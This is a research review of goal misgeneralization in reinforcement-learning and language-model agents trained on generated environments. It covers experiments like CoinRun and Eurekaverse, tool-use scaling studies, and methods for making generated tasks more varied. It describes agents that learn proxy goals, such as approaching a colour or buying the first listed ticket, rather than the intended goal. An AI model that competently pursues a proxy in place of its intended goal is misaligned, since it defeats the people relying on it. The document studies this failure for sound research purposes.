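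Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the game's image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20 per cent of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem, and most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

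An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow shows up in both the red and green grids. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that each agent had learned to detect its target mainly through one grid, and that the choice of grid was arbitrary. An agent that relied on the green grid could go for a green line because of its color, regardless of shape. This explanation is partial, because an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only about half of the variation in its original choice between gem and line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the particular levels it trains on. Only one agent in a batch of 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Testing a single trained agent is therefore a weak check on a set of environments,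 because another agent trained the same way might learn a different goal.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) later found the opposite preference, with agents tending to generalise by shape more than by colour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes. They then tested every agent's choices between 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. The choices were orderly even though nothing in training had required the agents to choose consistently between objects. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of pairs left out of the calculation.

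Most of the agents had trained in two stages, with a different target in each. Features of the first target kept their influence after the second stage, even when the second target didn't share them. When the two targets did share a feature, the agents came to value it more strongly, and they valued the second target's new feature much less than they would have otherwise. By analogy, if a robot first learns to reach a red platform straight ahead and then a blue one straight ahead, the repeated direction could become more important to it and give it less reason to learn what platforms look like. OMNI-EPIC and Eurekaverse both continue training from earlier policies, so a constant in their first tasks might have lasting effects even if later tasks vary it. This is a guess based on mazes with two training stages, and a simple test would be to train the same robot on the same courses in a different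 order.

### Language-model agents

An early example with a language model involved no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating sums such as x + y − 3. Every example had exactly two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask the user for their values. It did this correctly with one or three unknowns. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples had included a question to the user, and the model still asked one when there were no unknowns, even though its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known.

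The closest recent experiment is *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), by researchers at the University of Washington, the University of California San Diego and Stanford. They used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on factual questions and mathematics, with tools such as web search and code execution. They added superficial cues to the prompts that strongly correlated with a particular tool but had nothing to do with whether the agent needed it. When the cue later appeared in tasks that didn't require the tool, unnecessary calls rose by up to 39 per cent. An incidental feature of the training tasks can therefore steer a modern agent, although the researchers planted this one deliberately. The result is better evidence of a learned shortcut than of a wrong goal, because an agent that makes an unnecessary search may still be pursuing the right answer.

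The shortcut in *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) was accidental. The researchers trained search agents in fictional worlds generated by fixed rules, without a language model. The training mostly carried over to real searches, but one type of question backfired because it rewarded agents for copying the question word for word into the search box. A property of the generated tasks therefore taught agents a bad habit, though the repetition came from the rules rather than a language model's preferences. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that environments based on fixed templates can easily make agents overfit to specific patterns, but they don't measure how often this happens.

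### Where the argument can fail

Most constant features will never become goals, some because the agent can't observe them. If every platform is red but the robot receives only distances, it can't learn a proxy based on redness. The intended goal must be observable too, as the disappearing lines in the maze showed. A robot that can't observe where the platform is can't learn to seek it, and will have to rely on whatever is constant. So before blaming a generator for homogeneity, researchers should check that the agent's observations include the thing it is supposed to pursue.

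The shared feature may also be harder to learn than the goal. Suppose every platform is 7.3 metres from the nearest wall. A robot could look for places at that distance from a wall, but driving towards a large visible object is surely easier. The experiments above probably overstate the danger, because researchers chose features they expected agents to learn. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely such failures are in practice. They suggest varying the fixed features of a training set one at a time and counting how many lead to a wrong goal. That count would be more useful for generated environments than another example of failure.

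A learned proxy does no harm if the constant holds wherever people use the robot. A warehouse robot whose loading platform is always straight ahead could work for years with the wrong goal. But designers can't always tell which constants will last. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurant tables for its user's meetings before the Covid-19 pandemic. Nobody would have listed the absence of a pandemic as a feature of its training data, but once the pandemic began, the assistant kept booking tables when its user wanted video calls.

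Given these conditions, the 0.33 from the probability model is not the probability of a wrong goal. If the robot had a 50 per cent chance of favouring the proxy when nothing separates it from the goal, and a 50 per cent chance of later meeting platforms in other directions, the overall figure would be about 0.08. These percentages are also invented, and the calculation leaves out sets where a few courses separate the proxy from the goal but are too rare to help. Including those sets would raise the figure.

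A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the agents have goals. Langosco and colleagues tested their definition, which compares optimising policies with arbitrary ones, in a simple grid world. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. However, they wrote the rules that produced these paths by hand rather than taking them from trained networks, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that their definition requires low reward without formally specifying how low.

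The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Brown and Young measured consistent choices, so it is reasonable to describe those agents as having preferences. The CoinRun agent is harder to describe that way, because its policy headed right while its critic favoured the wall. Describing an agent as having a goal is still useful if it predicts what the agent will do in a new situation. A robot that pursues "get as far forward as you can" should find its way around an unfamiliar wall and keep going, while a robot that just repeats the forward action will stop against it. Both would miss a platform on their left, but the first could end up much further from it.

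## How agents trained on generated tasks perform on changed ones

Most studies that test agents on changed tasks report a success rate or a count of goals reached, which shows how often an agent failed but not where it was heading at the time. For example, when the platform a robot is meant to reach stands to one side, a robot that drives competently past it scores 0, and so does a robot that falls into the first gap, although only the first has learned a wrong goal.

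### Courses that change as the agent trains

Eurekaverse's test had 20 obstacle courses, each at ten levels of difficulty. The obstacles came from earlier robotics studies and included staircases, stepping stones, a balance beam and poles that the robot has to weave between. Liang and colleagues kept these courses out of GPT-4o's prompts and made them independently of the human-designed training courses. They trained every policy with the same reward.

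On average, the Eurekaverse policy reached nearly two more of the eight goals than a policy trained on the human-designed courses. It performed almost as well as a policy trained directly on the test courses. A policy trained among randomly placed ramps and boxes never improved on the test.

Liang and colleagues also trained policies on fixed sets of model-written courses. One set came from the first round of generation and another from the last. For a third, GPT-4o saw its earlier courses and had to make each new one as different from them as possible. All of these policies did worse than the one whose courses kept changing. The researchers write that policies trained on fixed courses tend to overfit, whether people or a model wrote the courses. That would mean they do well on their training courses and badly on new ones. A low test score can't establish this, because a policy that never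 mastered its training courses would also score low. The paper's explanations for the first-round and last-round sets are about difficulty rather than overfitting. GPT-4o wrote the first courses without knowing what the robot could do, and the last ones suited a robot that already had skills from earlier rounds.

The courses written for variety are the most relevant to homogeneity. Their poor result suggests that variety isn't enough if the difficulty doesn't match the robot's ability, but it doesn't show that variety matters little. The courses may have differed less than their descriptions, because a model can invent a new obstacle and keep the old layout. Part of Eurekaverse's lead may also come from selection, since it trains eight policies in every round and usually continues with the best.

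The Eurekaverse policy also generally did better on a real robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1. Liang and colleagues tested it and the policy trained on human-designed courses on boxes, gaps, ramps and stairs, mostly with ten trials at each difficulty. With the Eurekaverse policy, the robot jumped gaps of up to 75 centimetres and climbed boxes more than 50 centimetres high, although it is only 64.5 centimetres long and 40 tall. It also coped with chairs and railings beside the stairs, which had not appeared in simulation. The other policy often triggered the motors' power protection, and it damaged the robot on the ramp, so the researchers stopped those trials.

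A robot that damages itself in a fall on a ramp lacks skill, but the fall doesn't suggest that it has the wrong goal. A wrong goal would be hard to see in this setup, because the policy receives the direction of the next goal as an input and earns reward for following it. But in the courses that Liang and colleagues print, most goals sit in the middle of an obstacle, so a robot that followed the obstacles and ignored the direction would usually end up in the same place. A forked course could distinguish the two behaviors if a row of platforms led one way and the commanded direction pointed another. A robot that jumped neatly along the platforms against its command would be pursuing a proxy goal.

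In *EnvGen*, Zala, Cho and colleagues (2024) also had a language model revise the training worlds in response to the agent's results, but their agents did most of their training in the original game. GPT-4 only chose settings for that game, such as the terrain, starting items and the chance of finding certain objects. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, the agent went through four rounds, each with 120,000 steps in generated worlds and 120,000 in the original game, then trained for another million steps in the original game. Its score, an average of its success rates that gives extra weight to rare achievements, was 32.2 per cent, compared with 26.4 per cent for the same kind of agent trained for all 1.96 million steps in the original game. In Heist, where the player must open three locks in a maze to reach a gem, adding generated worlds raised success from 25.9 to 37.7 per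 cent with 25 million steps in each case, although results varied a lot between random seeds.

These results show that generated worlds can help an agent learn a familiar game faster. They don't show how it would handle a changed one, and the Crafter scores come from the last million steps of training. Zala and colleagues included the ordinary game in each round to prevent overfitting to the generated worlds. About three quarters of the agent's steps took place there, so it was unlikely to keep relying on a proxy that worked only in the generated worlds. This safeguard is sensible when the real task is available for training, but designers often generate environments because they can't train on the real task.

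Zala and colleagues also varied the number of generated worlds per round while keeping the total number of steps the same. With one, two, four and eight worlds, the scores were 30.8, 29.1, 32.2 and 31.0 per cent, with no steady trend. The ordinary game supplied most of the experience every time, so this is only weak evidence that the number of worlds doesn't matter.

### Robot arms in rearranged scenes

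For each group of tasks from GenSim, RoboGen and BBSEA, Chen and colleagues trained a policy to imitate recorded movements, using camera images and the robot's joint positions. They then tested the policies after changing the scene's layout, the objects' colours and the robot's starting position.

GenSim's policies scored 0.32 for placing objects, 0.20 for pushing piles of pellets, 0.15 for stacking and 0.08 for assembling, where 1 is full success. RoboGen's and BBSEA's policies succeeded at none of their tasks. The gap between the systems is hard to judge because GenSim's scores include credit for partly finished tasks, while the other two results are success rates.

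Chen and colleagues suggest that changing the colours made GenSim's tasks especially hard for a policy that relies on camera images. They think GenSim's policies did better than the others partly because of how the system represents movement. A GenSim task needs only a few actions, each giving the gripper a position to move to, so a policy has fewer chances to go wrong. That advantage is unrelated to how varied the tasks are. They attribute RoboGen's weaker results to its identical starts and poor solutions.

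For BBSEA, they attribute the failures to the repetition of similar tasks and to test scenes that differed too much from the training data. Repetition could explain the failure on the drawer tasks, which had near-identical descriptions. However, BBSEA's tabletop tasks had some of the most varied descriptions in the study, and the policy trained on them also scored 0, so something other than repetition probably caused that failure.

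A more basic problem is that a policy can fail on changed scenes because it never learned the original ones. Chen and colleagues write that poor generalization typically shows up as good performance on training data and poor performance after changes, but they report only the scores after changes. The amount of training data is also unclear. The main text gives 40 recordings for each group, while the appendix describes 40 for each GenSim and RoboGen task. GenSim's 30 stacking tasks could therefore have 40 recordings in total or 1,200.

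The policies for GenSim and RoboGen also appear to have received only images and joint positions, with no written instruction. A policy trained on 30 stacking tasks would then have to infer from the images which task to do. If it had relied mainly on the objects' colours, changing them could leave it unable to identify the task. It would fail because it couldn't observe the goal, not because it had learned a different goal or was unable to stack.

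Recordings of the failed attempts could show why some of them failed. For example, an arm might be trained to put a red block on a blue one, with the red block always on the left. After the change, an arm that stacks whichever block is on the left has learned to use position instead of colour, while one that closes its gripper on empty air has only lost the ability to grasp. Both failures could get the same score, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often each occurred.

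### More worlds, or more tasks in each

Researchers have tested how the number of training environments affects tool-using agents. In *Agent-World*, the average score on four kinds of test rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent as the number of environments grew from zero to about 2,000, with smaller gains after 500. *EnvScaler* (2026) found the largest improvement over the first 20 environments. It also compared the descriptions of its training and test environments, and concluded that the gains didn't depend mainly on the similarity between the two sets. But new environments normally bring new tasks, so higher scores can reflect more practice as well as more variety.

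Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, varied the number of apps while keeping the number of tasks fixed. An app is a set of tools with its own kind of database, such as a shop where the agent can search for products and place orders. A language model wrote 64 of these apps, along with the tasks, starting databases and success checks. A stronger agent solved the tasks, and the researchers trained smaller language models to imitate its successful runs. They then tested the smaller models on AppWorld, an existing benchmark with different apps, and on four new apps from their own generator.

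The best number of apps depended on the number of tasks. For a model with 9 billion parameters, 8 apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, perhaps because the model could practise each set of tools more often. With 4,096 tasks or more, 64 apps were clearly better. For example, 64 tasks in each of 64 apps worked better than 512 tasks in each of 8. A lack of new material in the 8 apps doesn't explain this, since even 1,024 tasks per app typically used only about half of an app's tools.

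Varying the starting database had a similar effect. With up to 512 training examples, writing a new instruction for every example worked best. Beyond 4,096, fewer instructions, each paired with four different databases, worked better.

Szot and colleagues summarize the results of 849 trained models with a formula, fitted separately for each model size:

score ≈ σ( c₀ + c₁ log₂(A·S·D) ) × σ( b₀ + b₁ log₂ T )^ν

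A is the number of apps, S the number of starting databases per instruction, D the amount of irrelevant data in each database, and T the number of tasks per app. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The first factor sets the maximum score, and adding tasks per app only brings the score closer to it. On the largest training runs, which the researchers left out of the fitting, the formula's average error was 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.171 for a formula that used only the total number of tasks. Because A, S and D appear only as a product, the formula predicts the same effect from doubling the number of apps as from doubling the irrelevant data, so it can't be used to determine which kind of variety an agent most needs.

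They also compared two training sets of 32,768 tasks each. One had 32 apps, and the other had 64 apps, with fewer tasks per app and more varied databases. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Model size | AppWorld, trained on 32 apps | AppWorld, trained on 64 apps | New generated apps, trained on 32 apps | New generated apps, trained on 64 apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 38.4 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 |
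| 9 billion parameters | 53.0 | 56.2 | 56.0 | 63.0 |
| 27 billion parameters | 73.8 | 74.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |

Models trained on the more varied set always scored higher, but the largest model barely gained on AppWorld. The databases also differed, so the gains can't all be attributed to the number of apps. On another benchmark, ASTRA-Bench, the largest model scored 80.2 per cent before this training, 77.3 after training on 32 apps and 79.3 after training on 64. Training on generated tasks can therefore slightly reduce performance elsewhere, and here the less varied set reduced it more.

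New apps from the same generator are a weaker test than they appear, because an agent can do well on them while pursuing a proxy goal. If the generator always puts the right record first in search results, its new apps will probably do the same, and an agent that always picks the first result will pass. An outside benchmark such as AppWorld is less likely to share that pattern.

Szot and colleagues used imitation because running reinforcement learning for every setting would have taken too many resources. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar comparison with reinforcement learning, keeping the number of environments at 64 and the computing power and training signal the same. Agents solved 18.0 per cent of tasks in projects they hadn't trained on when all 64 environments were variants of a single software project, and 26.1 per cent when the environments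 were eight variants each of eight projects. Agents also improved on tasks with apps and websites. Changing only the content of an environment, while keeping its structure, didn't have the same benefit. The comparison is about the number of distinct worlds, regardless of who wrote them. *ReSyn* (2026) kept the total number of reasoning problems near 16,000 while varying the number of environments, and it also reports that task diversity was a main source of improvement.

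These comparisons are good evidence that training in a narrow set of environments makes agents perform worse in unfamiliar ones, once there are enough tasks to practise on. They don't show what the agents were trying to do when they failed. In AppWorld, for instance, a run counts as successful only if the agent reaches the goal without making unintended changes, so an agent that confidently refunds the wrong order gets the same result as one that can't find the refund tool.

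### What a direct test would need

None of these studies shows that repetition in environments written by a language model caused an agent to learn a wrong goal. The experiments that do show agents learning wrong goals, such as CoinRun, used features that researchers had fixed on purpose. A direct test would start with a feature that a generator kept constant without instructions to do so.

Researchers could ask a generator for several thousand platform courses without mentioning direction, then measure the direction of each platform. If nearly all of them are straight ahead, the researchers could make a second set by moving the platforms to random directions and changing nothing else. They would need to check that moving a platform didn't make a course impossible or much harder, and that the reward still worked in the new position. They would then train robots on each set for the same number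 of steps, with enough random seeds to see whether the result is due to chance.

The test courses would have platforms to the side, and the researchers would record each robot's path and score. The patterns below would suggest different explanations.

| Robots trained on the original courses | Robots trained on the edited courses | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the obstacles and drive past the platform | Reach the platform | The constant direction led to a wrong goal |
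| Fall, spin or stop | Reach the platform | The constant direction left a gap in their skills |
| Miss the platform | Also miss it | Something else, such as a platform they can't see |

The first row would still need a check that the robots trained on the original courses can turn. They could be tested on a course with a wall across the direct route and the platform behind it, still straight ahead of the start. If a robot steers around the wall and gets back on course, a lack of steering skill is probably not why it drives past a platform on its left.

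This experiment would show that a feature shared by all the generated courses can cause a robot to learn the wrong goal. To compare language models with people as course writers, researchers would also have to test robots trained on human-written courses.

Researchers who keep complete logs of tool-using agents may already have some of the evidence. They can search the failed runs for ones in which the agent competently finished the wrong task. In the airline example, they could also shuffle the flights so that the cheapest no longer comes first, then check which ticket the agent buys. An agent that searches correctly, fills in every passenger detail and buys the first ticket on the list would be much more likely to have learned a wrong goal than one that never completes a booking.

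## Methods for making generated tasks more varied

In that experiment, researchers would move the platforms themselves. Most people who build generators would rather get varied tasks directly from the language model. They have tried showing the model its earlier work, rewording the request, supplying random numbers and selecting among the results. These methods differ a lot in which features they can change.

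### An archive and a judge of interest

Faldor and colleagues tested whether OMNI-EPIC's task archive and its emphasis on interesting tasks make its output more varied. Because training is slow, they skipped it, ran 200 rounds, and counted every task as learned. One comparison system had no archive. Another kept the archive, but its prompt didn't ask for interesting tasks and no judge reviewed the tasks it generated. Each system ran three times.

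To measure variety, the researchers embedded each task's description and code, then used principal component analysis to project the embeddings onto the two directions in which the tasks varied most. They divided this plane into a grid, with 50 intervals along each axis in the main version, and counted the cells that contained at least one task. OMNI-EPIC filled more cells than either comparison system, with p below 0.05 on a Mann-Whitney test, and coarser grids gave the same result. Three runs per system are weak evidence for this claim. With so few runs, an exact version of the test can't give a p-value below 0.05 even if every OMNI-EPIC run beats every run of the comparison system, so the reported value probably comes from an approximation. In shorter runs that did include training, some of the differences weren't significant, which the researchers attributed to the runs' short length.

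Faldor and colleagues also tested whether OMNI-EPIC keeps producing new tasks. An earlier measure, ANNECS, counts the environments that are neither too easy nor too hard when they appear and that the system eventually solves. Their version, ANNECS-OMNI, adds the condition that a language model must rate the task as interesting compared with those already solved. Over five runs with training, OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both comparison systems, and its count was still rising when the runs ended.

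Other evidence supports their claim of continuing innovation. The three starting tasks contained no moving objects, but later ones had moving platforms, levers and buttons. The robots learned a smaller share of the tasks as the runs went on, and starting from an earlier policy helped them more, which suggests that the tasks were getting harder. The researchers also searched online for the same environments and found none, though they say they can't rule out that the model was reproducing its training data.

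The evidence from the judge is weaker. OMNI-EPIC's scores on ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI were identical because the judge rated every learned task as interesting. Faldor and colleagues take this as a good sign, but a lenient judge would have given the same result. In their system, GPT-4o judges what Claude 3 Opus writes, and models from different developers often favour similar answers. A feature that both models treat as normal won't count against a task. The count also rises only when a robot can learn the task, so part of OMNI-EPIC's lead may come from tasks whose difficulty better suits the robot.

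Many tasks on the map of the 200-round run fall into niches. In one niche, the robot always has to fetch something and bring it back, but the setting may be outdoors, in connected rooms or on two levels joined by a ramp. Faldor and colleagues suggest that such variations could make agents more robust. That seems right for a single policy trained on the whole niche, but OMNI-EPIC trains a separate policy for each task.

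The published code for the detailed run also contains constants that nobody requested. In five of the tasks, the object the robot has to touch or push is pure red: a button, a box, a row of dominoes and, in two tasks, a cube. In both cube tasks, the target zone is the same half-transparent green as in one of the human-written examples. The two tasks also have the same arena size, cube size, cube weight and target zone radius. The robot sees colour images, and each new policy starts as a copy of an old one, so a tendency to approach red things could carry over from task to task.

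The judge might even work against the variation that matters most here. In the original OMNI experiments, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 worthwhile tasks in the game Crafter with 90 deliberately boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that were extremely hard. GPT-3 decided which tasks were boring, and the system multiplied their chance of selection by 0.001. This helped the agent learn more of the worthwhile tasks. But a change in number can show which of two goals an agent has learned, as it did when researchers reversed the ratio of keys to chests. Faldor and colleagues' example of a learnable but pointless variation is kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions, which is the same kind of change as moving the platform to the robot's left.

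The archive's record of failures can also make tasks less varied. One failed pushing task led the model to leave pushing out of later platform-crossing tasks. Pushing returned in the two cube tasks, but only on a flat, static surface. Combining pushing with platform crossing might have been too hard, or the generated reward might have been poor, and the record of a failure doesn't show which.

### Several answers in one request

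Verbalized Sampling changes only the wording of the request. Zhang and colleagues (a different team from OMNI's) ask the model to sample five responses from the full range of possible responses and state the probability of each. In another version, every response must have a probability below 0.10, and lowering this limit makes the responses more varied.

In tests on poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time. The measure was 1 minus the average embedding similarity. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

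| Writing task | One answer per request | Five answers, no probabilities | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produces nearly all of the gain, while for poems and stories the probabilities seem to matter more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* compared plain requests for one answer, two answers and as many answers as possible, and found that the last gave the most varied set.

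Zhang and colleagues also compared versions of Tülu 3 70B from different stages of its training. On the poem task, the base model had a diversity score of 45.4 per cent. After preference training, single requests produced poems with a score of 10.8 per cent, or 23.8 per cent of the base model's diversity. Verbalized Sampling kept 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity, so the trained model could still write more varied poems than it did in response to single requests.

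One of their experiments comes closer to generating training tasks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths questions with every prompting method, another model wrote the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned three small models on each set. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8 per cent without this fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6 after training on questions from single requests, but rose to 34.3 with questions from plain lists, 36.1 with Verbalized Sampling, and 37.5 with a version of Verbalized Sampling that continued the conversation to ask for more questions. Harder or clearer questions could explain some of these differences, but the results suggest that the prompting method can affect how much a model learns from the generated tasks.

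Asking for too many answers at once lowers their quality, and a simulated world takes much more text than a joke, so a generator could ask for five short descriptions and then write each program in a separate call. However, the probabilities apply to whole answers, so the model may choose five unusual obstacles and still put the platform straight ahead every time. Zhang and colleagues aim to recover the base model's variety, but doing so would also bring back any habits that model learned from human programmers.

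### Several models, or an altered one

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* also tested whether models complement one another. The researchers gave 18 open models requests with many valid answers and collected 50 answers per request. They added up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divided the sum by the highest possible total. On requests from chatbot conversations, the best single model scored 23.8 per cent, choosing a model at random for each request scored 18.1, and taking half the answers from each of the two best models scored 25.6. On a smaller curated set, splitting the answers this way lowered the score from 47.0 to 45.6.

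Choosing the best model for each request would have given 33.0 per cent, so the models have complementary strengths. But this requires knowing the scores in advance, and a classifier trained to predict the best model reached 26.3 per cent on new requests. The best single model for the chatbot requests was one of the smallest, with about a billion parameters. It gave many distinct answers of fairly low quality. A model like that would probably struggle to write a working simulator task, so the model with the most varied output may not be the best choice for generating tasks.

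When a feature is the same in every generated task, adding another model varies it only if that model writes the feature differently. Adding three models that all place platforms straight ahead doesn't vary the platforms' direction, however much the models' obstacles differ. If the repeated feature comes from an example in the prompt, every model may copy it.

Another option is to alter the model itself. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared which weights mattered most when six small open models read creative instructions, such as "Surprise me", and uncreative ones, such as "Be precise". The researchers then scaled up the weights that were important only for the creative instructions. In one test, the models invented game-show challenges, a form of task generation. People rated the altered models' challenges an average of 0.40 standard deviations more original.

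The same change made the models' suggestions less useful in another test, which asked for new uses for everyday objects. Schapiro and colleagues also found evidence that the weights behind divergent thinking can't be separated from those behind factual reasoning. This could be a problem for environment code, because an original program still has to run. It might be safer to have the altered model propose tasks and the ordinary model write the code.

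### Drawing attributes before the model writes

According to *PRISM* (2026), existing methods rarely let people call up diversity on demand. For features that somebody can list, an ordinary program can do this. It draws the values at random and puts them into the prompt:

```python
angle = random.choice([0, 45, 90, 135, 180, 225, 270, 315])
colour = random.choice(COLOURS)   # 6 options
floor = random.choice(FLOORS)     # 5 options
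prompt = f"""Write a course with a {colour} platform and a {floor} floor.
Put the platform {angle} degrees from the robot's initial heading."""
```

The language model no longer chooses the direction, so its preference for 0 doesn't matter. There are 240 combinations, and 200 random draws would cover about 136 of them, with around 25 courses for each direction. Drawing each feature independently also removes correlations between features. If a model tended to make every platform on the left blue, a robot could learn to use colour as a cue for direction, but the program gives each colour to every direction equally often.

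The angle has to be relative to the robot's heading. If the prompt only specifies a platform to the north-west, the model may turn the robot to face north-west as well, which leaves the platform straight ahead. Other instructions can also interfere, such as Faldor and colleagues' instruction to make sure the robot can't go around obstacles, which favours bridges and corridors. The model could also include the requested angle in the description but not in the code, so researchers should still run `reset` and measure the actual angle.

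If the program supplies only a source of randomness, no one needs to list the features to vary. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) mentions one such technique, String Seed of Thought, which adds a random string to the prompt. The paper's own method trains a model to produce a different kind of output for each special marker. Both methods could vary features that nobody thought of, but the model determines how the string or marker affects the output. When the program draws attributes from a list, people know exactly what varies, but the model still controls any feature the list omits.

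### Rejecting tasks that are too similar

A similarity filter helps prevent near-copies by comparing each new task with the stored ones and rejecting it if the closest match scores above a threshold. In the set of simulated companies that Jeong and Yoon examined, a filter with a threshold of 0.99 would have caught most of the repetition behind the 8.3 per cent of tasks that had a near-identical match. The generator can then use its budget for other tasks, although the filter doesn't determine what those are.

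A similarity filter can also remove separating environments. Suppose a program contains 2,000 different words and numbers, all with equal weight, and a new version changes one number, so that `y=0` becomes `y=3`. The two programs have a cosine similarity of 1,999/2,000, or 0.9995, so almost any such filter would reject the new one. But if that number sets the direction of a platform in the robot's course, the two versions are especially useful as a pair, because nothing else can explain a difference in the robot's score. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing measured properties of the tasks, such as the platform's angle, and keeping any task with values that the existing tasks don't cover.

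### Randomising features in the code

Domain randomisation varies features of the simulated world from one episode to the next. For the platform, it takes two lines in `reset`:

```python
def reset():
    robot.place(x=0, y=0, facing="along x")
    angle = random.uniform(-pi, pi)
    platform.place(x=5*cos(angle), y=5*sin(angle))
```

A single program now produces platforms in every direction at a constant distance of five metres. This takes less compute than asking the language model for new courses, and it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Randomising positions helped in CoinRun even when it affected only 2 per cent of levels.

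Language models sometimes add randomising code themselves. In three of OMNI-EPIC's published tasks, the program places a cube or a tower of blocks at random. In the tower task's description, the robot faces the tower, but the code randomises the tower's position and always starts the robot with the same heading. This mistake made the task more varied. In three others, one with a drawbridge, one with a row of dominoes and one with a wall, everything the robot needs lies along a single axis from its starting point. The model randomised positions in only some tasks, and it kept the cubes red even when it varied their positions.

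Somebody therefore has to specify which feature to vary, and changing it can break the task. A platform moved behind a pit may be unreachable, and the generated reward may still rely on the platform's old position. A solver or a trained policy can catch many impossible layouts, but the reward has to be checked separately for the new positions.

### Training more where the agent falls short

Regret-based selection doesn't need anybody to name the constant. The regret of a policy π in an environment θ is the difference between the best possible return there and the return that π earns:

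G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. If the platform is to the left, a robot that drives straight ahead earns 0 when it could have earned 1, so its regret is 1. In a straight-ahead course its regret is 0. A system that trains more on high-regret environments will pick out the course on the left without any information about directions or proxy goals.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied the ideal version, minimax expected regret, in which the training objective is to minimize worst-case regret. They prove that any policy within ε of this optimum also scores within ε of the best possible on every mixture of environments in the same space. In their setting, the policy can observe which environment it is in, so some policy is optimal in all of them and has a worst-case regret of 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every environment,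 so its average regret over any mixture is also at most ε. Training for the average score has no such guarantee, because it can produce a policy that pursues a proxy goal when environments that separate the proxy from the intended goal are rare.

The guarantee requires a correct reward and covers only environments that the selection process can reach. It also assumes that training gets close to the minimax optimum. If the process finds environments that are close to the worst but not the worst, the bound weakens in proportion. If the robot can't observe everything, even the best policy may have unavoidable regret, and a modified bound accounts for this.

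They tested two practical approximations in their three grid worlds. Robust prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited levels that have high regret. They estimated regret either by calculating the best return in each level exactly or from experience, as the highest return so far minus the current policy's average return.

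In the maze that usually had its cheese in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of levels to be separating. All the regret-based methods worked with 1 per cent, and some with less. ACCEL with the exact calculation was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to 0.001 per cent. The level generators were hand-written, so these percentages may not apply to code written by a language model.

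The estimate from experience failed badly in the world with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The separating levels contained few chests, so high returns were rare. In the platform example, if no robot has ever reached a platform on the left, the highest return so far and the current average are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0 when the true value is 1. The course the robot most needs is then not selected. The estimate can also be too high because, as Zhang and colleagues note in OMNI, regret can favour tasks that are merely random. If a coin toss decides between rewards of 0 and 1, the highest return is 1 and the average is 0.5, so the estimated regret stays at 0.5 however long the agent trains.

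Selection also can't amplify something that never occurs. In the main experiments, edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a separating one, so there were no separating levels to find unless the generator produced them. In an additional test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could create separating levels. ACCEL could then prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even when the original generator never produced such a level. An editor that moves objects at random might shift the platform even if nobody suspects that its direction matters, but only if the editor is able to move the platform.

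OMNI-EPIC and Eurekaverse often respond to failure in the opposite way, by making tasks easier or, in OMNI-EPIC's case, avoiding similar ones. That makes sense if the robot lacks a skill, but if the robot is pursuing the wrong goal, the system may remove the course that could correct it. Eurekaverse already tests eight policies on every stored course, so it could compare the best score with the current policy's score. A large gap would show that the course is possible and worth keeping, though there may be no gap if all eight policies share a wrong goal.

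### Two hundred courses with the platform straight ahead

Suppose a generator has written 200 working courses, all with the platform straight ahead. The table shows what might happen if researchers used each method to revise or replace the set. A platform counts as off to the side if it is more than 10 degrees from the robot's heading. The shares are invented.

| Method | What happens | Courses with the platform to the side |
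|---|---|---|
| Archive and judge of interest | New courses build on similar old ones, and the judge may see a moved platform as a minor change | Probably none |
| Verbalized Sampling | Forty requests return five courses each | About 20 if it restores a base-model share of 10 per cent, none if the prompt's example fixes the direction |
| Four models | Each writes 50 courses | 10 if one model puts a fifth of its platforms to the side, none if all four share the habit |
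| Angle drawn before writing | A program gives each course an angle between −180 and 180 degrees | About 189 if the model follows the instruction |
| Similarity filter | It removes, say, 30 near-copies | None of the remaining 170 |
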